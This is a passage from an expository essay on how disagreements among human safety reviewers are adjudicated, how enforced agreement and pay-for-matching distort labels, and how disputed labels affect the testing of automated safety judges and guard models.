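Things unrelated to the output may influence adjudicators. If A speaks first and calls the stove answer helpful, B may not mention a small doubt. An adjudicator who reads the grades from top to bottom may look for reasons to support the first one.

The company can easily test for this by shuffling the order in which the adjudicator sees the two grades. If order has no effect, the adjudicator should choose the first grade shown about half the time. Choosing it in 31 or more of the 46 disputes would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so it would be good evidence of an order effect.

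The effect of seniority is harder to measure, because a senior reviewer may win arguments by being right. In the retinal study, specialist C's original grades had a kappa of 0.91 with the final consensus, compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for A and B. C may have noticed more disease or been more persuasive, and the grades alone are not enough to tell which. Asking everyone to write down a reason before the discussion, and letting the most junior person speak first, would at least make it easier to disagree with a respected colleague.

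Suggestions from a model raise a similar problem, as in the crowdworker study that Tallam describes. They can increase the model's score without making it more accurate. Suppose a model and a reviewer each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 68% of outputs. Now suppose the reviewer sees the model's answer first and copies it without thinking on 30% of outputs. The reviewer is still right 80% of the time, but the two now agree on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.68 = 77.6%. A company that scored the model against the reviewer's answers would see the model's score rise by almost ten percentage points.

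Adjudicators are perhaps more exposed to this than first reviewers, because they see only difficult cases and have more reason to want help. JudiBench keeps models away from first reviewers to protect them, and uses models later to flag cases and propose answers. A company could also have each voter record a grade before opening the proposals. It could then count how often the proposals changed a vote, and use a few test cases with known facts to check whether voters moved towards the right answer.

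### Written reasons and precedents

A recorded grade of "blocked" gives reviewers very little guidance on later cases. A useful written reason includes the fact that decided the case, the rule that applied and why the adjudicator rejected the closest alternative. For an answer about using a camping stove indoors, it might read: "A camping stove can produce a fatal amount of carbon monoxide indoors. Advice to open a window does not make this safe, so the answer is not cautious."

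The company can turn that reason into a precedent by saying which other cases it covers. It might decide to block any answer that recommends using a fuel-burning appliance indoors, unless the manufacturer designed the appliance for indoor use. Reviewers could then grade an answer that recommends using a charcoal barbecue in a garage without another discussion. The precedent would not cover an answer that explains why people die from using camping stoves indoors. The company should say so, because a reviewer in a hurry may otherwise block every answer that mentions a stove.

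The safety benchmark from Li and colleagues uses a similar structure for automated judges. Each of its 84 safety labels has a reusable specification that defines the label and lists forbidden and permitted behaviour. A language model then uses the specification to write criteria for each prompt, including exemptions such as objective discussion of a concept. These prompt-specific criteria produced the gain in agreement with human labels. Judges given only the general specification matched the human labels on 86.86% of responses, slightly less often than judges given a generic safety instruction. The experiment tested language models, not people, but it suggests that a company shouldn't expect much from a longer definition of "suspect" unless the company also shows how the definition applies to real cases.

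Precedents can also spread an early mistake to every similar case that follows, and a growing collection of them can gradually change what the grades mean. Each one should therefore have a date, an owner and a link to the original output, so that someone can withdraw the precedent and find the grades it affected. Tallam similarly recommends rechecking earlier batches after correcting a rubric.

### Leaving a case unresolved

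Sometimes adjudicators cannot choose a grade yet. A necessary fact may be missing, two rules may conflict, or the company may never have decided which of two values takes priority. Forcing a grade in these cases creates a reference label that looks as certain as any other.

JudiBench allows part of a case to stay unresolved. If reviewers can't settle one judgement, such as whether an image and a request are risky in combination, He and colleagues exclude that judgement from training and scoring but keep the reliable ones. Three of the 123 groups of related test cases contained an unresolved judgement. In the myeloma study, if one annotator declined to answer a question, the haematologist decided. If both declined, the question was dropped from the evaluation without adjudication.

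Excluding unresolved cases makes the remaining set easier. Kunilovskaya and colleagues started with 61 papers for their hand-checked set and kept 41. They dropped a paper if a third annotator couldn't settle how many annotation tasks it had, or if at least two annotators found more than three difficult tasks in it. These exclusions are reasonable for a set that needs dependable labels, but a system that scores well on the 41 might do worse on the other 20. Anyone who excludes unresolved cases should report how many there were and what they had in common.

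A company also has to decide what to do with an output while its label is unresolved. It can mark the label "unresolved" and hold delivery of the output. The record should state what is missing and who can supply it. A toxicologist may be able to settle a question about fumes, but a question about how much a chatbot should warn competent adults needs someone with authority over policy. Without a named person and a deadline, unresolved cases will tend to pile up, and reviewers may learn to use the status to avoid hard decisions.

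### How rarely papers report the procedure

Readers of a published dataset often can't tell which procedure produced its labels. Mei and colleagues found a description of the procedure in roughly 30% of the papers they reviewed. Of those papers, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the ratings and 17% used some form of consensus. Majority voting, the most common method, was therefore reported in only about 11% of all the papers.

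Even a paper that mentions its procedure for resolving disagreements may leave out important details. Among papers that gave the number of annotators, 20% had two, so a majority vote could not resolve their disagreements. Some papers kept only the samples on which all annotators agreed, which avoids the need for a procedure but removes every disputed case from the results.

*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined papers that applied machine learning to social data. Just under half of those with new human labels didn't report whether several people had labelled each item, so readers couldn't know whether there had been any disagreements to resolve.

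Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They list adjudication among the details that papers often omit. Papers that created a dataset were much more likely to report quality controls, including adjudication, than papers that used people to evaluate a model's outputs. Yet readers of safety claims most need model evaluations to explain how disputed outputs came to be labeled "safe". Missing details don't prove that researchers skipped a step, and the extraction can contain errors.

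The missing information would fit in a few sentences. The company would need to say who settled the 46 disagreements between A and B, what that person saw before deciding, how many cases stayed unresolved, and whether anyone rechecked the 154 outputs A and B had agreed on.

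## How enforced agreement changes what the grades mean

Once someone has settled the 46 disagreements between A and B, the company will probably want fewer next month. It could hold meetings to compare grades, retrain the reviewer who differs most, or pay reviewers for matching. Any of these can raise agreement, either by improving the reviewers' judgment or by changing what they mean by "suspect", and the agreement figure looks the same in both cases.

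### Drift in a reviewer, a team or the guidelines

Label drift is a change over time in what a grade means in practice. Different checks detect different kinds of drift. Reviewer B might become more tolerant of advice about medicines after reading hundreds of harmless examples. Reviewers A and B might become more tolerant together. Or the company might rewrite the definition of "suspect", so that the same output correctly gets a different grade in September than in March.

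| What changed | Agreement within the team | New reviewers who read only the current guidelines | The team regrades old outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| one reviewer's use of a grade | usually falls | side with the other reviewers | only this reviewer departs from the old grades |
| the whole team's use of a grade | stays the same or rises | disagree with the team | everyone departs in the same direction |
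| the written definition | may not change | agree with the team | everyone departs, but only on cases that the revision covers |

Most companies track only agreement within the team, which can miss a change that all the reviewers share. A rewritten definition is easier to spot because there is a document to read. But if someone pools labels from before and after the rewrite, a rise in blocked outputs between March and September could come from either the chatbot or the new wording.

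Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a user guide for a text-coding program, distinguishes stability (whether coders repeat their own earlier codes), replicability (whether independent coders produce the same codes), and accuracy (whether the codes match a trusted standard). A team whose members' grading has drifted in the same direction may be stable from week to week and agree almost perfectly, even though nobody outside the team could reproduce its grades.

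### How agreement can rise without better judgement

Discussion can produce conventions that nobody writes down. Suppose reviewers A and B argue about an answer on herbal sleep remedies and settle on "cautious" because any supermarket sells the remedies. The next week they apply the same reasoning to paracetamol, which supermarkets also sell but which can destroy the liver in overdose. They now agree more often, but a new reviewer who has read only the guidelines won't know about the supermarket rule.

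Krippendorff's objection to consensus applies here. Agreement is evidence about the written instructions only if the instructions are all the coders share. If they have also discussed the cases, their agreement may come from those discussions, and another team with the same document might grade quite differently. Krippendorff warns that discussing the instructions, settling doubts by consensus, or giving thorough but undocumented training produces "deceptively higher" agreement. Hiring coders who know each other well has the same effect.

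Reviewers can also replace a hard judgement with an easily spotted cue. Judging whether an answer about medicines could hurt someone takes knowledge and thought, but anyone can check whether it contains the words "see a doctor". Suppose half the answers in a batch are dangerous, and the phrase appears in 90% of the safe answers and 50% of the dangerous ones. If two reviewers try to judge the danger, and each is right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes, they agree on 68% of answers. If both instead pass every answer with the phrase and fail the rest, they agree on nearly all of them, but each is right only 70% of the time. If the company then trains its chatbot on those grades, the chatbot will learn to add the phrase.

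Enforced agreement is most likely to distort the middle grades, because reviewers agree on them least. If A and B stopped using "suspect" and wrote "cautious" instead, their observed agreement on the same 200 outputs would rise from 77% to 83% and their kappa from 0.55 to 0.65, but A would hold back 14 outputs instead of 34. This can happen without anyone planning it, because reviewers can end up arguing over any "suspect" grade, and one who has lost a few of those arguments may start writing "cautious" to avoid another.

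Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, describe the general danger as "buying reliability at the cost of validity". They point out that researchers usually respond to a hard classification by narrowing the instructions until coders agree. But a text may contain too little information to settle its category, carry several meanings, or fit two categories equally well. Baden and colleagues call the resulting disagreement valid if it can be replicated. On this view, a company could show a disputed answer to a second group of reviewers. If they also split between cautious and suspect in about the same proportions, the split reflects something about the answer, and forcing everyone to choose cautious would remove that information from the data. If the second group all chose the same grade, the first split was more likely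 an error.

Finally, the company can raise agreement by changing who does the grading. Suppose A and B agree on 90% of outputs, but each agrees with C on only 60%. Average agreement among the three pairs is 70%. If the company replaces C with someone who agrees with A and B 90% of the time, the average rises to 90%, although A and B grade as before. C may have been careless, or may have been the only one who knew that a camping stove fills a room with carbon monoxide. In the retinal study by Krause and colleagues, a rule that dropped whoever disagreed most often could have removed the specialist who noticed the most.

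### Paying reviewers to match

Rewards for agreement give even a reviewer who understands the rules and judges well a reason to misreport. Suppose a reviewer thinks an output is "suspect" but estimates a 55% chance that a colleague will call it "cautious", a 35% chance of "suspect", and a 5% chance each of "helpful" and "blocked". If the company pays 10 cents for every match, reporting "cautious" earns the reviewer 5.5 cents on average, 2 cents more than honestly reporting "suspect".

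Paying for close grades as well as exact matches wouldn't fix this, because the reviewer would still do better by reporting "cautious". On average, "cautious" would be 0.5 steps from the colleague's grade, and "suspect" would be 0.7 steps away.

A and B's table shows how easily such an incentive could appear. A called 20 outputs suspect. B called eight of these suspect, six cautious, four blocked and two helpful, so "suspect" was still A's best guess at B's grade. But if B changed two of the eight to cautious, the counts would be six suspect and eight cautious. A would then match B more often by reporting "cautious" for all 20, even if A still thought they were all suspect. If A did that, B would have less reason to report "suspect", and the grade could soon disappear.

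A payment of this kind rewards reviewers for saying what they expect each other to say. It gives them no reason to report something that only one of them knows, which is often the most useful thing a reviewer can contribute. C would lose money by blocking the stove answer unless the others also knew about carbon monoxide. Ranking reviewers by how often they match, and retraining those at the bottom, creates much the same incentive without money.

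### Observers in the 1970s

Psychologists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when they hired students to record children's behaviour in classrooms and playrooms. They usually checked the observers by having two people watch the same child, and the observers usually knew when they were being checked.

In the experiment closest to this question, observers adjusted their standards to suit whoever was checking them. Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973), in *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, had two assessors check the same observers at the same time. Each assessor used a different version of the code for disruptive behaviour. When the observers knew that a particular assessor was checking them, they consistently agreed more with that assessor than with the other. When they didn't know about the check, they agreed much less with both, and they recorded less disruptive behaviour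 than either assessor did.

Knowing whose opinion counted was enough to make these observers converge, even without payment. If a company has one senior reviewer check everyone's grades, agreement with that reviewer could therefore rise while the others learn the reviewer's habits instead of the written rules.

Other experiments measured how much observers' work changed when they thought no one would check it. Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, found a marked drop in accuracy for every observer. Taplin and Reid (1973) put the average drop at 25 percentage points by the first day of secret checking, in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*. Reid's observers had little training and used 33 categories, which might explain much of the drop. But Taplin and Reid add that Romanczyk and colleagues found an even larger drop in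 a 1971 version of the study, with only nine categories and observers who had at least three months of training and experience.

Taplin and Reid then tested whether different instructions would prevent the drop. They trained 18 undergraduates to code videotaped interactions between mothers and children, until each matched a set of prepared answers at least 70% of the time for two days running. They told one group that nobody would check their work after training, a second that someone would check a random fifth of it, and a third that there would be checks on announced days. They secretly scored everyone throughout.

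Accuracy fell by an average of 16% as soon as training ended, and the three groups didn't differ significantly. The group with announced checks was more accurate on check days than on the days around them. Each group had only six people. Later passages of the tape may also have been harder, since accuracy tended to fall as the behaviour on screen became more complex, but that wouldn't explain why only the group with announced checks improved on check days.

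Taplin and Reid call the fall "observer drift", but it came all at once and then levelled off. That looks more like people taking less care than like a gradual change in what the categories meant. The fall matters to the company mainly because agreement on a test day may overstate agreement on an ordinary one. The study also dropped six students who had failed to master the code, a quarter of those who started. That may have been sensible, but the figures therefore describe only people who had already learned to match the prepared answers.

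A small unpublished pilot shows how much agreement can fall when observers don't expect to be checked. Reid and DeMaster, in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, trained two observers in a preschool until they agreed at least 80% of the time, then told them that no further checks were possible. Their agreement fell from 82% to 27% overnight and stayed between 23% and 42% for the next nine days. Two other pairs, who expected occasional announced checks, averaged 76% and 72% agreement on the days of those checks and between 57% and 66% on days when they were checked secretly. Midway through, these four students happened to attend a lecture about Reid's earlier experiment with secret checks. Their agreement rose nearly to its trained level that day and dropped again the next.

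Two groups of raters can also reach the same level of agreement while applying a code differently. In a master's thesis from about 1974, *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, Wildman had 16 students record disruptive behaviour in a nursery school. A graduate student trained four pairs, and the other four pairs worked out their own interpretation of the code. Average agreement was 0.66 in both groups, but the pairs with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour.

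Wildman's students also agreed more with their own partner (0.70) than with members of other pairs (0.62), and more when they knew about the check (0.68) than when they didn't (0.64). Over the six days of recording, agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69. We can't tell from the thesis whether the students were getting better at applying the code or only applying it more alike.

Two further experiments support the same conclusion. In *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, observers who worked in pairs agreed significantly more with each other than with a prepared record of what had happened. Kent et al. (1977), in *Observer reliability as a function of circumstances of assessment*, had three groups of four observers record classroom behaviour from videotape for 22 days. Agreement was considerably higher when observers knew who was checking them and when, when no monitor was there to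 stop them cheating, and when the researchers compared observers within a group instead of across groups.

These studies used small numbers of students, and ticking a box when a child leaves a chair is simpler than judging whether an answer is safe. They also mostly reported raw agreement, uncorrected for chance. They are still good evidence that agreement measured between regular partners on an announced day is the most flattering figure a company could choose. They provide less evidence about slow drift over months, because most lasted only days or weeks.

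### Votes that split three ways

A high agreement figure can also come from a later round of grading than readers assume. In *GuardTrace-VL*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built training data for a guard model that checks an AI system's reasoning as well as its final answer. Three AI models labelled each example safe, potentially harmful or harmful. All three agreed on 4,625 of the 9,862 training examples, split two to one on 4,950, and each chose a different label for the other 287.

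The agreement among those first votes on the 287 examples is easy to calculate. No two votes match, so observed agreement is zero. Every example has exactly one vote for each of the three labels, so chance agreement is one in three. Fleiss' kappa is therefore

$$\frac{0 - 1/3}{1 - 1/3} = -0.5.$$

Any positive kappa for these examples must come from ratings made afterwards. Three safety experts took over the 287 examples and chose one correct analysis and one typical wrong one for each. They had more expertise than the models and may also have seen the models' arguments. Strong agreement among the experts would increase confidence in the final labels, but it wouldn't show that the examples were clear to begin with, or that three new experts who saw only the examples would agree as strongly.

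A training procedure can remove dissent on a large scale. For the 4,950 examples with a two-to-one split, Xiang and colleagues trained the guard to prefer the majority's label and reject the minority's, as if the minority had been wrong. As a partial check, another AI model decided which was wrong whenever the trained guard disagreed with a label, and 726 of the guard's errors became extra training examples. But if the guard had learned a mistake from the majority, it would agree with the mistaken label, and this check would miss it.

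The middle label makes up about 24% of the training examples but only 14% of the 2,000 test examples, all of which human experts audited. Experts may be less willing than AI models to use a middle label, or the difference may come from the material, since half of the test examples came from outside sources and some came from AI systems that contributed nothing to the training set. Having the experts label a random sample of the training examples would help distinguish between these explanations.

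### When training towards agreement is proper

The company should still train A and B to follow its policy. A labelling task is prescriptive if it asks reviewers to apply one written policy, and descriptive if it asks for their own opinions. The company's task is prescriptive, because a user's treatment shouldn't depend on which reviewer is on duty. A reviewer who keeps applying a personal standard, even sincerely, is therefore making mistakes.

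The same training would ruin a descriptive task, such as finding out how much risk customers will accept. It's also a mistake for a company to collect labels for one purpose and use them for the other. If reviewers trained on a policy agree on 95% of outputs, the company can't claim that 95% of people find its safety standards reasonable.

A written policy has to change as new cases arrive. For example, reviewers who applied the precedent about fuel-burning appliances to older outputs would rightly disagree with some of the original grades. A company that treated every such disagreement as an error would be stuck with the definitions it wrote before it had seen the new cases.

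Krippendorff says that if coders invent new codes while working, the researcher should ignore those codes in the current data but can use them to improve the instructions for the next round. He also accepts understandings that coders come to share while a project is developing, provided the researcher can pass them on to someone else. So teams can keep talking, as long as they write down what they learned and then test it on people who weren't part of the discussion.

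A practical test for a changed grade therefore has two parts. New reviewers who have only the current written guidelines should reach the new grade, and the team should be able to name the fact or policy decision that makes it better than the old one. The supermarket rule fails the first part because nobody wrote it down. Writing it down would fix that, but the rule would still fail the second part, because where a medicine is sold doesn't determine whether an overdose is dangerous. The rule about fuel-burning appliances passes both parts.

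### A check on 100 frozen outputs

The company can't detect drift in its reviewers' standards from its monthly totals. If the share of outputs graded suspect falls from 10% to 4%, the chatbot may have become safer or the reviewers more lenient. To check for drift, the company can have reviewers regrade a frozen reference set, a group of outputs whose original independent grades it keeps unchanged. Because the outputs are the same, a safer chatbot can't explain a change in their grades.

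Suppose reviewer C grades 100 outputs in January, before any meetings about difficult cases, and the company locks the grades away. A and B grade the same outputs in February and again in December, without seeing C's grades. The numbers are invented, like those in the table of 200 outputs.

| | February | December |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both match the original grade | 70 | 65 |
| Only one of them matches it | 12 | 2 |
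| A and B agree on a different grade | 8 | 28 |
| Neither matches it, and they also differ from each other | 10 | 5 |
| **Agreement between A and B** | **78** | **93** |
| **Each reviewer's agreement with the original grades** | **76** | **66** |

In February, A and B match C about as often as they match each other, so C's grades look like those of any other member of the team. By December, A and B match each other on 93 outputs, but each matches C on only 66. The whole rise in agreement between A and B comes from outputs on which they agree on a grade other than the original. These rose from eight in February to 28 in December, while the number of outputs on which all three grades match fell from 70 to 65.

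Something has moved A and B in the same direction, and greater care can't easily explain it. Suppose every output has one right grade, and A, B and C were each right 88% of the time at the start, with unrelated mistakes. A and B would then agree on about 78 outputs, as they did. To reach 93 by making fewer mistakes of this kind, each would have to be right about 96% of the time. They would then match C's old grades on about 85 outputs, not the observed 66, and they would agree against C on about 11, not the observed 28.

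The fall from 76 to 66 is weaker evidence on its own, because chance could explain much of a ten-point change in 100 outputs. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the rise from 8 to 28.

The check doesn't show whether the December grades are better or worse. C may have been wrong, or the company may have changed its policy for good reasons. To find out, someone has to compare the 28 outputs with the dated changes to the guidelines.

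| Original grade | Grade from both A and B in December | Outputs | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | cautious | 4 | new rule on medicines for children |
| cautious | blocked | 3 | new rule on fuel-burning appliances indoors |
| suspect | blocked | 2 | new rule on fuel-burning appliances indoors |
| suspect | cautious | 11 | none |
| cautious | helpful | 8 | none |

Nine of the changes follow a written rule, and all nine made the grade stricter. The other 19 have no written reason, and all of them made the grade more lenient. Random mistakes by C would probably have gone in both directions. C originally graded 15 outputs suspect, and 11 of them moved to cautious. Those 11 are the most urgent, because the company would once have held them back and would now deliver them.

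The company could next give the 28 outputs to two reviewers from outside the team, with only the current guidelines. Suppose they agree with A and B on all nine documented changes but on only four of the other 19. The new rules would then seem to work as written, and most of the undocumented changes would depend on something A and B know or assume that the guidelines leave out.

That might be the supermarket rule, but it could also be real knowledge. Perhaps A and B learned from a pharmacist that one common combination of medicines is harmless, and graded accordingly without telling anyone. The outsiders would disagree with them either way. A pharmacist who hasn't worked with the team could check the answers about medicines. If A and B are right, the company should add the fact to the guidelines. If they are wrong, it should look for other outputs that went to users for the same reason.

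### Safeguards against drift

Outside reviewers are the best protection against a convention that the whole team shares. They shouldn't train with the team or ask it questions, because the test is whether the written guidelines are enough. Having two outsiders grade 100 outputs each adds 200 grades, which is affordable a few times a year. The company should compare the outsiders' grades with each other and with the team's. If the outsiders agree with each other on 80 outputs and with the team on 65, the team probably has unwritten rules. If they also agree with each other on only 65, the guidelines are probably unclear to everyone.

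Double grading should be part of the ordinary work, without reviewers knowing which outputs a second person will also grade, so that the measured agreement reflects a normal day's grading. The company can tell reviewers that it does this without saying when, but it shouldn't expect the announcement alone to improve their work. The students in Taplin and Reid's study did no better after hearing that someone would check a random fifth of their work. Pairing people who don't usually work together would also keep the agreement between regular partners from overstating the whole team's reliability.

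Each label should include the version of the guidelines the reviewer used. Suppose the rule on fuel-burning appliances raises the share of blocked outputs from 7% to 9%. With version numbers, an analyst can see that the rise began the day the new rule took effect, and can regrade a sample of older outputs before comparing the two periods. Each revision should also list the earlier decisions it overturns. The company should keep the old grades when it adds new ones, because it will need them to detect drift later.

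Regular regrading can reveal drift in individual reviewers. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* uses coders' agreement with their own earlier work to measure drift and decide whether they need more training. At the example company, this would show whether only B had become more lenient or A's grading had shifted too. If both had shifted, more training from the same trainer could make things worse.

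A frozen set also becomes less reliable with use. Reviewers start to recognise the outputs, and if they discuss one in a meeting, their next grade for it is no longer independent. To limit this, the company can use just a third of the set at each check and mix those outputs into the normal queue. It also needs to add new outputs, with new independent grades, as the chatbot's uses change. A set from a year when the chatbot answered only household questions can't show how reviewers' standards have changed for questions about medicines.

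## Using disputed labels to test automated judges and compare models

Human reviewers can't grade every output of a busy chatbot, so a company may use a language model as an automated judge. To test the judge, the company usually collects human grades for a sample of outputs, reduces them to one reference label per output, and counts how often the judge's grades match those labels.

Reducing reviewers' grades to one label hides how divided they were. Suppose ten reviewers decide whether to deliver or hold back each of 100 outputs. They are unanimous on 80 and split six to four on the other 20. Two judges each match the majority on 90 outputs, but the first makes all its errors on split outputs and the second on unanimous ones.

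| | Majority labels matched | Individual votes matched |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 90 of 100 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Second judge | 90 of 100 | 820 of 1,000 |
| A perfect copy of the majority | 100 of 100 | 920 of 1,000 |

Each time the first judge departs from the majority, four reviewers agree with it. No reviewer agrees with the second judge on any of its ten errors, so it is much more likely to have missed something obvious. A company that looked only at the 90% figure would have no reason to prefer either judge. The last row shows that a judge giving one answer per output can't match more than 92% of these votes.

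### Individual votes and majority labels in BabelSafe

The gap between votes and majority labels can be large. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BabelSafe, a safety benchmark in 13 language settings with rules drawn from AI regulations. They had five language models label each item and kept it only if at least four gave it the same label, safe or unsafe. They then gave ten people per item the relevant rule and asked whether the item broke it.

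For chatbot responses, the dataset's labels matched 72.6% of individual human judgements and 82.7% of majority labels, with ties counted as mismatches. The check covered 260 responses, 20 in each language setting, so the dataset's label matched the human majority on 215 responses and did not on the other 45. Given the 72.6% match rate overall, between 12% and 23% of the individual judgements on those 215 responses must have disagreed with the dataset's label.

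The pattern of disagreement suggests that people's objections clustered on particular responses, rather than being scattered by carelessness. If each person independently had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on every response, a majority of ten would match it about 89% of the time, but the actual figure is lower. Some of the labels on those responses may be wrong, or the rule may allow either answer. This isn't surprising, because Zhao and colleagues wrote the responses to lie close to the boundary of a rule. But at least four of five models had agreed on every response, and this didn't guarantee that people would agree too.

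Disputed labels make the test results for BabelGuard, Zhao and colleagues' guard model, harder to interpret. Its larger version caught only 49% of the responses labelled unsafe, but some of those it missed may be responses that most people would have judged safe. If about half the responses are labelled unsafe, and all the labels without majority support are among them, then roughly 35% of the unsafe labels lack that support. Even this generous estimate wouldn't account for all of the 51% that the guard missed.

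### Which of two models is safer

Which of two models appears to produce more blocked outputs can depend on whether they are compared by majority labels or by votes. In a hypothetical example, models X and Y each produce 100 outputs. For every output from X, 40% of reviewers would choose blocked. For Y, all reviewers would choose blocked on 30 outputs and none would on the other 70. By majority label, X has no blocked outputs and Y has 30, but the average share of votes for blocked is 40% for X and 30% for Y.

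| Measure | Model X | Model Y | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that most reviewers would block | 0% | 30% | X |
| Average share of reviewers who would block an output | 40% | 30% | Y |
| Outputs that at least one reviewer in a large pool would block | 100% | 30% | Y |

How X's outputs should be counted depends on why 40% of reviewers objected to them. If those reviewers noticed a danger that depends on the user, such as drinking alcohol with a medicine, they may be right about a large minority of users, and counting the outputs as harmless would be a serious mistake. If they applied a stricter standard than the company's policy, the majority label is closer to what the company wants to know. The average vote isn't necessarily the probability of harm, because 40% of reviewers can object to an output that hurts nobody.

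I'd publish the distribution of votes for both models, because the two need different remedies. Everyone recognises Y's 30 bad outputs, so a decent filter should catch most of them. A filter won't help much with X until someone decides whether X's outputs are acceptable.

The majority result in the table also assumes a very large pool of reviewers. With only a few randomly chosen reviewers per output, some of X's outputs will by chance get a majority for "blocked".

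| Reviewers per output | X's outputs with a majority for blocked, on average | Y's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 35% | 30% |
| 5 | 32% | 30% |
| 7 | 29% | 30% |
| 9 | 27% | 30% |
| 25 | 15% | 30% |
| 101 | 2% | 30% |

With five reviewers or fewer, X looks slightly worse than Y even by majority vote. Two companies could compare X and Y using the same procedure and recommend different models because one used three reviewers and the other used 25.

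### Forced choice and every defensible grade

So far each reviewer has had to choose one grade, but a reviewer may think that two are defensible. The vote then depends partly on how that person breaks the tie. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so that more than one rating can be correct. The paper compares forced choice, where the reviewer picks one option, with response sets, where the reviewer marks every reasonable option.

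Take the question "should the company hold this output back?" A reviewer's response set can be yes, no, or both. Suppose 10% of reviewers accept only yes, 40% accept only no, and 50% accept both. If the last group is forced to choose, 40% of its members say yes and 60% say no. The forced-choice votes are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{yes} \\ \text{no} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.4 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

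The matrix describes how reviewers turn a response set into a single choice, and the column on its right gives the share of reviewers with each set. Only 30% vote to hold the output back, but 60% (10% + 50%) consider doing so defensible.

Suppose that for a second output, 30% of reviewers accept only yes and 70% accept only no. The forced-choice votes are again 30% yes and 70% no, but this time only 30% consider holding the output back defensible. Nobody could distinguish the two outputs from the votes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves that even if reviewers make no mistakes, the votes determine the response sets only when the form has a separate option for every possible set.

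For a yes-or-no question, the company can meet this condition by adding "maybe" and telling reviewers to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Four grades have 15 possible response sets, so letting reviewers tick more than one box would be easier than offering a separate option for each set. This takes little extra time, but it lets a lazy reviewer tick every box, since that is never wrong.

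Guerdan and colleagues include reviewers' mistakes in the full model. If $\theta^*$ holds the shares of reviewers who would choose each response set on careful reflection, $E$ describes their slips, and $F$ is the forced-choice matrix, the observed votes are

$$O = F(E\theta^*).$$

In simulations, the forced-choice step generally distorted the ranking of judges more than the slips did. Slips affect only the human labels, so every judge is compared with the same noisy labels and the ranking often stays the same. Forced choice affects both the human labels and the judges' answers. If undecided people tend to say "not toxic" and one judge says "toxic" when undecided, that judge will match few of their votes even if it considers the same options reasonable.

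In the simulations, collecting three ratings per output instead of one helped more than any other change. But a single rating on a form that covered every response set worked about as well as three on a form that didn't, so redesigning the form could be cheaper for the example company than tripling the number of reviewers.

### Choosing a judge when the votes are ambiguous

Guerdan and colleagues also tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity in online comments, using human ratings from the Civil Comments dataset. The published ratings don't separate "not toxic" from "hard to say", so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share ($\beta$) of the people in this combined group would also have accepted "toxic".

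The assumption changes which comments count as toxic. The study counts a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. If $\beta$ is zero, at least half of the raters must vote toxic. If $\beta$ is 0.3, and everyone who voted toxic would also accept the label, votes from 29% are enough.

The next table shows how often the chosen judge's allow-or-suppress decision matched the one based on the human ratings under each assumption. One method picks the judge that best matches the majority label, and the other picks the judge with the smallest mean squared error between its response sets and the human ones.

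| Assumed $\beta$ | Judge chosen by majority match | Judge chosen by mean squared error | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The paper's headline result is that the usual method can select a judge that performs 34% worse. This figure comes from the row for 0.3, where majority matching selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which made the right decision on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. At 0.2 or below, however, majority matching selected the best judge and mean squared error selected a much worse one.

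Nobody measured $\beta$ for the human raters. Guerdan and colleagues argue that 0.3 is plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44. This is fairly weak evidence, since the other three judges were between 0.04 and 0.11. The study shows convincingly that the choice of judge can depend on how people resolve ambiguous cases, but not that response-set measures always choose the better judge. According to a summary on daily.dev, the published experiments cover nine commercial models and eleven rating tasks, and the multi-label approach identified high-performing judges.

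Estimates of how much toxic content a model produces are even more sensitive to $\beta$. In the Civil Comments study, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments. A company that wants to report such a share should collect the response sets instead of guessing $\beta$. If it only needs a judge for filtering, it should score candidate judges on their decisions to deliver or hold back outputs.

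### Judges that disagree with one another

Taking the majority verdict of several automated judges is a poor substitute for human labels if the judges apply different definitions of safety. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six language models to assess responses on six yes-or-no criteria. One set of 300 requests concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another set of 56 concerned more obvious harms such as violence, self-harm and crime.

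The table gives the percentage of matching verdicts and Krippendorff's alpha for the English responses.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions: agreement | Alpha | Violence and crime: agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Warnings | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
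| Cultural sensitivity | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

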